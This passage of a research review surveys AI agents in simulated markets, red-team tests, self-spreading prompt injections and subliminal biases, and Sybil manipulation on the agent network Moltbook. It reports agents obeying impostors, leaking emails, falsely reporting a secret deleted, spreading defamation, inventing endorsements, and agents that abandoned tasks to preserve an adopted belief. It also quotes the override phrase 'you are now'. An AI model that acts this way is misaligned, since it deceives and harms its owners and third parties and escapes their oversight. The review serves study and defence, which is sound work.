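Most of the partners in these scenarios were fallible rather than dishonest, so the results are better evidence of the harm from excessive caution than of how well the models would catch a liar. Chu and Huang also supplied the odds, which an agent in a real market has to estimate for itself.

### A simulated market with dishonest sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers and businesses both use agents. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or building contractors, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The customer is satisfied only if the order includes every requested item and the business has every requested amenity, such as parking. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

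When given the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred lowered customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

This may be partly because agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the type of business, they chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better, but an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal first. The habit also lets a business win orders by replying quickly rather than offering a better price. In contrast, the order of the search results made little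 difference to the leading models.

In a further test, some businesses put dishonest text in their descriptions: fake awards, invented customer reviews, false warnings about rivals, and prompt injections of two strengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also resistant, although a strong injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews alone won extra payments from the two small models.

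The ranking is out of date because it covers 2025 models. In the simulated market, a restaurant that lied to one customer's agent couldn't lose later business for it, and agents couldn't learn from a bad purchase. In a longer simulation, reputations might reduce cheating, or dishonest sellers might fake them.

### What is private information worth in a bargain?

Sellers can also gain from information they keep to themselves. Suppose a desk is worth $120 to the office manager, and her agent can make the dealer one final offer. The desk cost the dealer either $60 or $80, with equal probability, and only the dealer knows which. The dealer accepts any price that covers its cost.

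An offer of $80 always succeeds and gains the manager $40. An offer of $60 gains her $60 if the dealer paid $60 and nothing if it paid $80, or $30 on average. Her agent should therefore offer $80. A dealer that paid $60 then makes a profit of $20, which it would have lost if the agent had known its cost. Asking the dealer what it paid wouldn't help, because it would do best to answer "$80" in either case.

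Private information can also prevent a deal that would have benefited both sides. If the dealer's cost is equally likely to be $40 or $100, an offer of $100 gains the manager $20 for certain, while an offer of $40 gains her $80 half the time, or $40 on average, so her agent should offer $40. If the cost is $100, the dealer refuses, although any price between $100 and $120 would have left both better off.

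*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether language models exploit this kind of advantage. A buyer and a seller bargained over a cheap item such as a bag of rice. Each had a limit, the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest the seller would accept. In each of up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. In some trials, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only its own and the range containing its opponent's.

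Theory predicts that the informed agent should capture most of the gain from trade. The table shows the buyer's average share when both agents run on the same model.

| Model | Both agents know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.9% | 70.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | 69.4% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.3% | 66.1% | 36.9% |
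| GPT-5.5 | 50.1% | 59.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.1% | 58.3% | 34.5% |

The uninformed agent did better in every case. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that it opened with an ambitious price and the informed agent moved towards it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar result from a different negotiation, in which agents formed fairly accurate beliefs about what the other side wanted, but sellers made concessions without getting enough in return.

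The informed agents made misleading claims, but these didn't earn them a larger share. A GPT-5.2 judge rated their honesty at 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. In one trial, a seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The same judge rated the uninformed agents as slightly too trusting.

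Training could change this. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its own profit. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the total gain from trade, and a trained seller by 35% to 47%, depending on the training method. The trained agents also became less honest, although they were not directly rewarded for deception. With one method, a trained seller obtained an average price above the buyer's limit, so untrained buyers were agreeing to deals that lost them money.

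### Does a stronger model get better terms?

Anthropic tried this with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). It gave 69 of its employees a budget of $100 each and had Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. Four copies of the market ran at once. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody in two of them, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Afterwards, the employees exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

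People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Half of the items sold for $12 or less, so these differences are sizeable. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price comparison covers only completed sales, so it may overstate the advantage if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

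The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Customers who can't tell that their agent bargains badly have no reason to replace it. No agent needed to lie for the weaker agents to do worse, and Anthropic hadn't made the market especially competitive.

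A stronger model doesn't always get the larger share, though. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer who privately knew how much demand to expect, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Within a single company's models, the stronger one tended to do better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gain and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. But when selling to other companies' best models, Alibaba's best Qwen model kept 27%, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker can affect its share more than its general ability does.

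Instructions mattered even more. The discount factors in the prompts, which told the agents how much value they would lose by delaying, explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. But in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. This may be because telling an agent to "negotiate hard" mostly changes its tone, while a discount factor changes which offers are worth accepting.

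Stronger models were better at avoiding basic mistakes. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check before a weaker agent can sign a contract.

### Six agents and twenty testers

All these experiments restricted what the agents could say or do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test with far fewer restrictions. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents with their own email accounts, file storage and long-term memory, and let them run commands on their own virtual machines. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, and talked to people and each other on the chat service Discord. For two weeks,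 twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper presents eleven case studies of what went wrong or could go wrong, and several attempts that failed.

Each agent had an owner, but agents often obeyed other people. One gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails and later the full text of nine, none of which concerned him. Another refused to disclose a social security number when someone asked for it directly, but released the whole email that contained it. In a third case, an agent recognised an impostor who used its owner's display name in a channel where they had already spoken. It then accepted the same impostor in a new private channel and deleted its own memory files on request.

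Some agents also misreported what they had done. One researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its local email setup and announced that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. Another agent that relied on this announcement would have been misled, even though no one intended to deceive it.

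Agents also passed false or harmful material to their peers. One researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules in a document that the researcher could secretly edit. The agent followed harmful additions about half the time at first, but by rewording them the researcher eventually got it to comply every time. The agent also shared the document with another agent without being asked. In a later test, a researcher posing as its owner gave the same agent a false and defamatory story about a named person. The agent emailed the story to its contacts and tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

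The habit of passing on claims about people also helped once. A researcher asked two agents to move a file, and only one complied. The agent that refused later warned the other that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the other said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of this decision in the second agent's memory files, so the warning may not have had a lasting effect.

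Agents resisted several other attacks. One refused more than a dozen variations of a request involving disguised instructions, including an attempt to make it broadcast a malicious message to other agents. Another refused to alter stored emails, although it had the technical access. An agent also refused to forge an email's sender, even when the researcher presented this as a harmless exercise.

In another case, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the story. But they checked it by asking the supposedly stolen Discord account, and they treated each other's agreement as further evidence. If the story had been true, the thief could have given them the same reassurance, and they had no independent way to find out.

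### What case studies can say about frequency

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures can happen, which takes only one case, and state that they didn't try to estimate failure rates. Dividing the eleven main cases by the total number of cases in the paper wouldn't give a failure rate, because the researchers didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

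Persistent testers will usually find a weakness even if attacks on it rarely work. Suppose an attack works once in 100 attempts. If twenty people each try it 15 times, there is about a 95% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If the attack works once in ten attempts, success is almost certain. In either case, the published account would probably describe one successful attack, although the second weakness is ten times as serious.

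The conditions also made failures more likely than in a careful deployment, because the researchers deliberately ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. But some real owners probably ignore it too, and a determined attacker could keep trying for longer than two weeks.

Estimating a failure rate requires a fixed set of attacks, repeated under known conditions. *ClawSafety* (2026) takes this approach, using the *Agents of Chaos* cases to guide data collection for its benchmark. But a benchmark's failure rate applies only to the attacks it includes. To estimate how often agents will be deceived in practice, researchers would also need to know how often people attempt each attack and what permissions the targeted agents have.

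## How do harmful instructions and false beliefs spread between agents?

Agents often take other agents' output as input, so an attack on one agent can reach many others. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, an agent emailed a researcher's defamatory story to its contacts.

Suppose the buyer's agent reads a dishonest listing and writes a note about the dealer in a file that all the office manager's agents share. The next week, her budgeting agent reads the note and repeats it in a report, which a third agent reads. By then the dealer may have deleted the listing, but the note is still in the file. The later agents have less reason to be suspicious of the text because it comes from another of her agents rather than a stranger's web page.

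An agent can pick up an instruction, a belief or a change in behaviour from another agent. For example, a note might contain an instruction to pay a particular dealer early and pass the advice on. It might also contain a false claim that the dealer has won an award, which agents could repeat without being asked. A change in behaviour is harder to trace, because an agent might become more aggressive or less truthful after talking to another agent even though no single message told it to.

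### An image that copied itself

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) was an early simulation of an instruction being copied from agent to agent. Each agent ran on a small model that could read text and images, usually LLaVA-1.5, and had a personality, a short chat history and an album of up to ten pictures. In every round, the researchers paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and saved the picture.

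Gu and colleagues altered a picture so that agents would tend to choose it from their albums and then produce a particular harmful sentence. They put it in the album of one of 256 agents. By the 24th round, about 98% of the agents were producing the sentence. They also simulated a million agents, starting with 1,024 infected ones to reduce computation, and nearly all had produced the sentence before the 32nd round. According to their formula, starting with one infected agent would have taken about 14 more rounds, even if the picture had infected every agent that received it.

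Written instructions infected no agents in these tests, but other researchers got text to spread in the same year. Cohen and colleagues built a worm that travelled between users' AI assistants by email, and Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* studied prompt injections that make each agent pass them to the next. Anderson cites *Prompt Infection* as an early study of how misbehaviour spreads between agents.

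### When does an infection die out?

Gu and colleagues also adapted a standard model of infectious disease. Let c be the share of agents that carry the picture, β the probability that an infected questioner passes it to a clean partner, and γ the probability that an infected agent loses it in a given round. The share of carriers then changes at the rate

βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries. The first is halved because only the questioner can infect its partner, and each agent is the questioner in half of its chats.

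An infected agent keeps the picture for an average of 1/γ rounds. When almost all other agents are clean, it infects an average of β/(2γ) of them before it recovers. If that number is above one, the infection spreads until the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise (β ≤ 2γ), the infection dies out.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents start with the picture and β is 0.8. If each agent has a 10% chance of losing the picture each round, it infects four others on average before it recovers, compared with only 0.8 if the chance is 50%. The table applies the formula round by round.

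| Round | Infected agents, 10% recovery | Infected agents, 50% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 122 | 3 |
| 20 | 592 | 1 |
| 30 | 744 | 0 |
| Long run | 750 | 0 |

The first outbreak stops growing at 750 infected agents because by then only a quarter of their partners are clean. Each infected agent then infects one new agent before recovering, instead of four, so new infections only replace the agents that recover.

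In the simulation, agents recovered when new pictures pushed the altered one out of their albums, so albums of only two pictures slowed the spread. In one version of the test, 56% of agents with two-picture albums were producing the harmful sentence in round 16, compared with 89% of those with ten-picture albums. In some failed attacks, the picture kept spreading quickly, but fewer and fewer of the agents carrying it produced the sentence.

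### Ideas that agents pass on by persuasion

Agents in the 2024 simulation saved every picture automatically, but in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to be persuaded to adopt an idea and pass it on. The researchers used a language model to write and repeatedly improve instructions that would make one agent promote a belief, keeping the versions that spread best.

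The first experiments used teams of six coding agents, one of which promoted a belief to the others. An agent counted as infected only if its own memory file clearly advocated the belief by the end. A passion for whale welfare spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and among those running on Gemini 3 Flash. In one run with Haiku, agents that were supposed to be writing software began designing a whale translation project. The belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4.

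Some of the infected Gemini agents abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and set up files to preserve the belief. They also discussed isolating agents that had not joined them. Seriously harmful actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent sent requests to the cloud system that hosted it.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then tested longer chains. After an infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one, the researchers wiped both agents' conversation history, so an idea could survive only in the agents' files. The researchers modelled this design on OpenClaw, the framework used in *Agents of Chaos*. In OpenClaw, one file becomes part of the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads at the start of every session.

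Beliefs often changed as they passed from agent to agent along the chain. A message about American dominance turned into a remark that the agents depended on a particular kind of computer and operating system. A call for AI rights became a general appeal to treat other minds as real. The messages kept spreading but lost much of their original content. Messages that agents copied word for word changed less.

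The researchers also tested messages that asked agents to take a specific action, from saving a line of advertising to deleting a user's files. All four actions spread through chains of Haiku and Gemini agents. Haiku had never adopted a harmful ideology in these chains, so resistance to one kind of message did not guarantee resistance to another.

Where an agent stored one of these messages made a large difference to what happened at the next meeting.

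| Where the agent stored the message | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass it on | Next agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File that becomes part of its system prompt | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that an infection tends to grow if each agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the probability that an infected agent infects the next one. Two meetings are therefore enough when p is 55%, but six are needed when p is 17%.

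Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions cut infections almost to zero. New messages developed specifically to overcome the warning also failed. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to clean up its own file. Having a task also reduced the spread, mostly because infected agents focused on their work and did not pass the message on.

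### A preference carried by a number

*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) used subliminal prompting, which relies on odd associations that language models have between unrelated things. For example, a model told to love a certain three-digit number may become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The message in the study contained nothing that an agent could recognise as an idea.

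Weckbecker and colleagues arranged six agents in a chain, all running on the same small Qwen model. They told the first agent to favour a number linked to a particular animal and to spread its enthusiasm for that number, then let each agent talk to the next. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal and asked every agent for its favourite animal. Conversations about random numbers also changed the answers, so they used those conversations for comparison.

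The first agent named the lion about 20 times as often with numbers linked to lions as with random numbers. The ratio fell to about six for the second agent and about two for the sixth. The effect was still statistically significant in the sixth agent for three of the ten animals tested.

The multiples are large partly because the model normally named the lion so rarely. With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often as normal. It can't have done so in more than 100% of its answers, so the normal rate must have been below 0.08%. The sixth agent named the lion 9.4 times as often as normal, which is less than 1% of its answers.

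Weckbecker and colleagues also tested for an effect on truthfulness, using three agents and a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions. The third agent answered 73.8% of questions correctly after conversations about numbers linked to wrong answers, and 74.2% when the numbers were linked to right ones. The model scored 78.7% with neutral instructions and no conversation, so discussing either set of numbers lowered accuracy far more than the hidden association did. The paper's original subtitle referred to "viral misalignment", but the conference version of *Thought Virus* refers to "spreading subliminal biases", which fits these results better.

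### Why was one kind of spread easier to stop?

Anderson concludes that the risks Papadopoulos and colleagues studied are currently easy to mitigate, while subliminal associations would be much harder to filter or monitor. The most likely reason is that subliminal associations are harder to recognise. A message that urges an agent to adopt a belief and recruit others has a familiar pattern, and the warning tells the agent to look for it, but a conversation about a number contains no claim to reject and no request that looks harmful.

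But a hidden message can carry much less information than a visible one. A visible message can name a file, an action and a reason, and agents can copy it exactly, so the tenth agent may receive the same instruction as the second. The hidden association with lions got weaker along the chain and could only make an answer slightly more likely. The effect also depends on the model, and the same number might not make another company's model any more likely to favor lions.

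The two experiments don't allow a fair comparison of defences. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their warning against messages designed to defeat it. Weckbecker and colleagues argue that filters would miss their attack because the messages never mention the animal, but they don't report testing a filter. A monitor might well flag agents that keep praising a number for no reason, even if it couldn't identify the number's effect.

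Agents' behaviour can also drift without a hidden code. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents with default settings became more antisocial just by interacting with other agents over many turns. Repeating the system prompt often made this worse. The paper's explanation is that models also have traits, such as agreeableness, that the prompt doesn't mention, so repeating it doesn't restore them. Directly reinforcing those traits reduced the drift. A written reminder that works well against a recognisable message can therefore still fail against a gradual change in character.

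### The contact list that never existed

False beliefs can spread without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted. All the agents dropped their other work to try to recover the list, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

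The false belief spread without any agent lying. The empty file existed only because of the original mistake, but it looked like independent evidence. Each agent that joined the search gave the others another reason to think there was something to find. Reid and colleagues point out that agents running on the same model are likely to share blind spots, and that free-form messages make a mistaken claim look like a valid one. If the first agent had been required to state where the list was stored, the second might have noticed that the first had no answer.

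A similar case occurred in the AI Village, a long-running public project in which agents pursue goals together. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the agents have memory files, their own virtual computers and a group chat. When the goal was to reduce global poverty, Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and four Claude agents emailed charities about it.

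According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, the only charity to reply was Heifer International, which declined twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents about the refusal, but added that the charity had "validated" the tool and that this counted as "social proof". Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote to other organisations that Heifer had adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 at first correctly understood the rejection letter it received, but eventually claimed that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Its memory contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim.

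Copying explains only part of this. In a later project, the same agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists and invented users and testimonials, though no other agent had misled them this time. AI Village also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up much the same claims about Heifer as Haiku, apparently independently. Agents that repeat the same falsehood may have copied it from one another, or they may run on similar models that make up similar things. Blocking messages between agents would help only with copying.

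### Who talks to whom, what they remember and what they run on

A system's topology, meaning which agents can communicate with each other, affects how far an infection spreads. Suppose one of six agents is infected and each contact passes the infection on half the time. If the infected agent can reach all the others directly, it infects 2.5 of them on average. If the six form a chain with the infected agent at one end, the average is just under one, and the agent at the other end is infected only 3% of the time. In a star, where every message goes through a central agent, an infected outer agent infects 1.5 others on average and an infected central agent infects 2.5.

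Experiments broadly support this. When Papadopoulos and colleagues let the promoter contact only one teammate, who could then contact the rest, infections dropped sharply because most stopped at that teammate. Weckbecker and colleagues found that the association weakened with distance, and they expect systems built around a central agent to be especially vulnerable because every agent is close to the centre. But they found no significant change when replies also travelled back down the chain. The effect of denser networks is less clear. Weckbecker and colleagues cite the same earlier study both for the claim that dense networks spread errors less and for the claim that sparse ones do. Extra links could increase or reduce the spread of errors, because they bring an agent more false messages but also more corrections.

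Memory lowers the recovery rate. An infected agent with no lasting memory is clean again when its session ends, unless another agent reinfects it. The contact list survived because it was saved in a file, and the most infectious agents in the chain experiment were those that had rewritten their own standing instructions. However, *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that auditing or disabling memory is not enough to stop harmful goals from carrying over from one session to later ones. The researchers gave the first agent its harmful goal through its system prompt to see what could happen if a model had one, so the experiment doesn't show how often such goals arise.

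A mixture of models can stop an outbreak if some of them are immune. In the growing outbreak above, each infected agent infected four others on average. If 80% of the agents ran on a model that always refused the message, only one in five partners could be infected. Each infected agent would then infect an average of 0.8 others, and the outbreak would die out. This protection disappears if the susceptible agents deal mostly with one another.

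Mixing models also helps less against an attacker who has prepared for it. Gu and colleagues ran half their agents on LLaVA and half on InstructBLIP, and nearly all of both kinds became infected because the researchers had designed the picture to work on both models. More capable models are not always safer either. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every message that asked it to act and spread the request, even when the researchers put the message in its standing instructions.

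### Do simulated rates apply to deployed systems?

Most of these simulations made spreading easier than it would usually be. Gu's agents only chatted with random partners and saved pictures, and ran on a model that is now several years old. Weckbecker's agents had no task besides conversation. Papadopoulos's chains mostly paired agents that had nothing to do, and used messages that had already survived several rounds of selection.

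When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a local copy of Moltbook, the social network for agents, the same methods no longer produced successful messages. Agents trusted a public post less than a direct message, and unrelated posts weakened its effect. An infected agent's own posts were too vague to infect other agents. The researchers achieved moderate spread on one model, but only after combining the message with conventional malware. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread ideas this way but no evidence that any was very successful.

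Deployed systems also differ in their filters. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of prompt injection on a six-agent system designed to resemble one in commercial use. The injections succeeded 31.2% of the time without added defences and 4.2% of the time with four added defences. If every success also made the victim pass the injection on, an outbreak would need more than three contacts per agent without the defences and about 24 with them. With the defences, an office assistant that works with five others would be below the threshold, but an agent that writes to a codebase read by a thousand others might not be, even if the injection succeeded only once in 200 attempts.

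An agent's permissions affect how much damage a harmful instruction does more than how far it spreads. An agent that can only draft text may be unable to carry out an instruction to move money, but it may pass the instruction to an agent with access to the bank account. The number of infected agents is therefore a poor measure of harm, because one infected agent that can make payments could do more damage than a hundred that only take notes.

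Ideas may also spread weakly in a laboratory because the researchers tested the wrong ones. Anderson suggests that it may be hard to simulate the ideas that would emerge and spread in real groups of agents. In the 2026 Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. Those agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat on their task, so they needed little persuading. Papadopoulos's agents had to give up ordinary work for an unfamiliar cause, which is much harder to get an agent to do.

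## How can false identities and coordinated accounts mislead agents?

Agents often treat what their peers say or do as evidence. The buyer's agent reads reviews before it picks a dealer, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face pointed to what other agents were doing. This evidence is weak if one party is behind all the peers. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to sway a vote, a reputation score or an apparent consensus.

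*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed the problem for peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or run calculations for one another. These systems guard against a hostile computer by giving the same job to several computers, but this fails if one computer is using several names.

Suppose five real customers each give a chair dealer 2 stars out of 5. The dealer then creates twenty accounts that each give 5 stars, which raises the average from 2 to (5 × 2 + 20 × 5)/25, or 4.4. The median, the middle rating when all are put in order, stays at 2 through the first four false ratings, but the fifth raises it to 3.5 and the sixth to 5. Six false voters can likewise outvote five honest ones. The agreement procedures for Byzantine agents have the same weakness. Four participants can withstand one liar, but if the liar registers a second account, the group has five participants and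 two liars, and withstanding two liars takes at least seven participants.

### When is another false account worth its cost?

Adding another false account is profitable if it brings in more than it costs. Suppose each extra star in the dealer's average rating brings in $200 of profit. The first false rating raises the average from 2 to 2.5, which is worth $100, while the twentieth raises it from 4.375 to 4.4, which is worth $5.

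| Cost of each false account | Accounts the dealer creates | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50 | 4.73 |
| $10 | 12 | 4.12 |
| $50 | 3 | 3.13 |
| More than $100 | 0 | 2.00 |

A site can therefore reduce the damage without making false accounts impossible. In a vote, however, false accounts gain the attacker nothing unless they change the result, so an attacker who needs six votes will compare the cost of all six accounts with the value of winning. Attackers can also spread that cost by reusing the accounts for later votes or listings.

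Douceur showed that it is hard to limit how many identities one party can create without a central authority. A system can test whether two identities are separate by setting a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two difficult puzzles at once. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests take place at different times, one computer can take them in turn and pass as any number of participants. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either, because if three members' word is enough, an attacker with three accepted identities can admit as many more as it likes.

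Douceur concluded that large systems need an authority to certify identities, although this authority may be indirect, such as the body that allocates internet addresses.

### A social network with almost free accounts

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a Reddit-style site where AI agents post, comment and vote. Many of its agents run on the OpenClaw framework, which can wake an agent every few hours to look at the site. The site soon reported 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and counted only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each (*Hacking Moltbook*). Nothing limited how many agents an owner could register. The site also had no way to check whether an agent or a person with a script had written a post.

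Most registered agents were inactive. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised October) found about 185,000 active agents in an analysis of over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

Meta bought Moltbook in March for an undisclosed sum and hired its founders, according to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'*. The Decoder quotes a Meta executive who said the site's value lay in a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry would be the kind of central authority Douceur had in mind if it tied each agent to one person.

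### Crowds that may have been one operator

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in a two-week sample and posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated operation. Their comments varied more than those of ordinary accounts, so a filter for repeated text would probably have missed them.

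The four accounts' share of all comments on the site could have been much smaller than 32.4%. Li had fewer than 450,000 comments from fourteen days, whereas Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, collected 2.2 million from the first twelve days.

These accounts also affect a well-known finding about which posts agents reward. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that posts they classed as attacks scored 309 on average, compared with 51 for other posts, and concluded that the site's ranking system amplified hostile content. The four highest-scoring posts, with 585,000 to 731,000 points each, were all attempts to manipulate agents, mostly with talk of awakening and freedom. Three of them came from accounts in Li's group of four.

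Those scores probably don't reflect what agents liked. Zhang and colleagues counted only 27,269 agents in their sample, and at most about 10,000 were active on any one day. One of the posts they studied described a flaw that let a program cast many votes at once, so an attacker may not have needed extra accounts. They found 15,915 attacks in total, and without the four top posts, the average score of an attack post would have been at most 136, less than half the published figure.

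Zhang and colleagues also found that 13.7% of agents showed signs of coordination, such as numbered names, identical posts or activity at the same times. In the largest case, 136 agents posted the same text 2,411 times to claim units of a cryptocurrency. This doesn't prove that they had one owner, because anyone who wanted the currency may have had to post that text. The 13.7% also includes agents that merely replied to their own posts, but it could miss agents whose operators were careful to avoid all of these signs.

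### Why do the counts of hostile posts disagree?

Three studies produced very different figures for hostile content on Moltbook. Zhang and colleagues searched for keywords and classed 31.9% of the attacks they found as social engineering, which manipulates the reader, and 3.7% as prompt injection. In *When Agents Talk* (2026; reprinted in the essay *No Agent's Land*), the AI security company 10a Labs classified posts with a language model and found that 18.28% were toxic, manipulative or malicious. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) reported that prompt injections made up 18.85% of a first sample and 10.07% of a larger one.

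Zhang's percentages are shares of the attacks, while the others are shares of all the content examined. The table puts them on the same basis.

| Study | Content examined | What it counted | Share of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 483,065 posts and comments, 9 days | All attacks | 3.3% |
| | | Prompt injection only | 0.1% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts, 17 days | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | 18.28% |
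| | | Malicious only | 1.48% |
| Keane, first sample | 47,735 posts and comments | Prompt injection | 18.85% |
| Keane, larger sample | 137,014 posts and comments | Prompt injection | 10.07% |

Definitions explain much of the remaining difference. Most of the 10a Labs total consists of "manipulative" posts, a category that includes appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric. 10a Labs warns that this category may be too broad, and its reviewers disagreed with the model more often on it than on the others. The 1.48% figure is more reliable because a security specialist checked the posts that the model had marked as malicious. These posts included scams, attempts to steal credentials and instructions to install untrusted software.

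Keane's definition of prompt injection includes embedded marketing, which made up 16.7% of the cases in the first sample. The largest category was attempts to give an agent a new identity. One of its keywords, "you are now", could also appear in a harmless welcome message. Keane calibrated the keywords against a manual review of 500 items but doesn't report how often they were wrong.

Zhang's categories are also unclear. The paper gives no example of the largest, "API injection", which makes up 61.5% of attacks. Its example of prompt injection is the post about the voting flaw, which exposed a bug in the site rather than hiding an instruction in an agent's input. The paper's separate scan found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including commands to ignore earlier instructions, almost nine times the number of prompt injections in the main count.

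Sampling also affects the measured rate of harmful posts, because a few accounts can produce a large share of them. 10a Labs found two accounts, probably with the same operator, that posted 7,179 spam messages on 31 January, almost 5,000 of them within one minute. If the classifier marked all of these as harmful, they made up 17% of its harmful posts, and leaving them out would lower the overall rate of harmful posts from 18.28% to 15.6%. A study that began the next day would have missed them.

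Keane similarly attributes the fall from 18.85% to 10.07% to one account, which was behind 27% of the cases in the first sample but only 3.1% in the larger one. But the reported figures are inconsistent. The first sample contained 4,209 cases among 47,735 items, which is 8.8%, so by these counts the rate rose slightly. Keane made the larger sample by expanding the first, yet the account's cases drop from 1,137 to about 428 (3.1% of 13,799). The warning about prolific accounts is sound, but this comparison can't show how much one account changed the rate.

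### Did the agents or their owners decide what to post?

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion based on lobsters or called for the end of humanity. Li investigated whether agents had produced these ideas by themselves. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, but its owner disrupts that pattern by telling it to post. Li therefore divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of four, four and four hours give 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours give more than 1.

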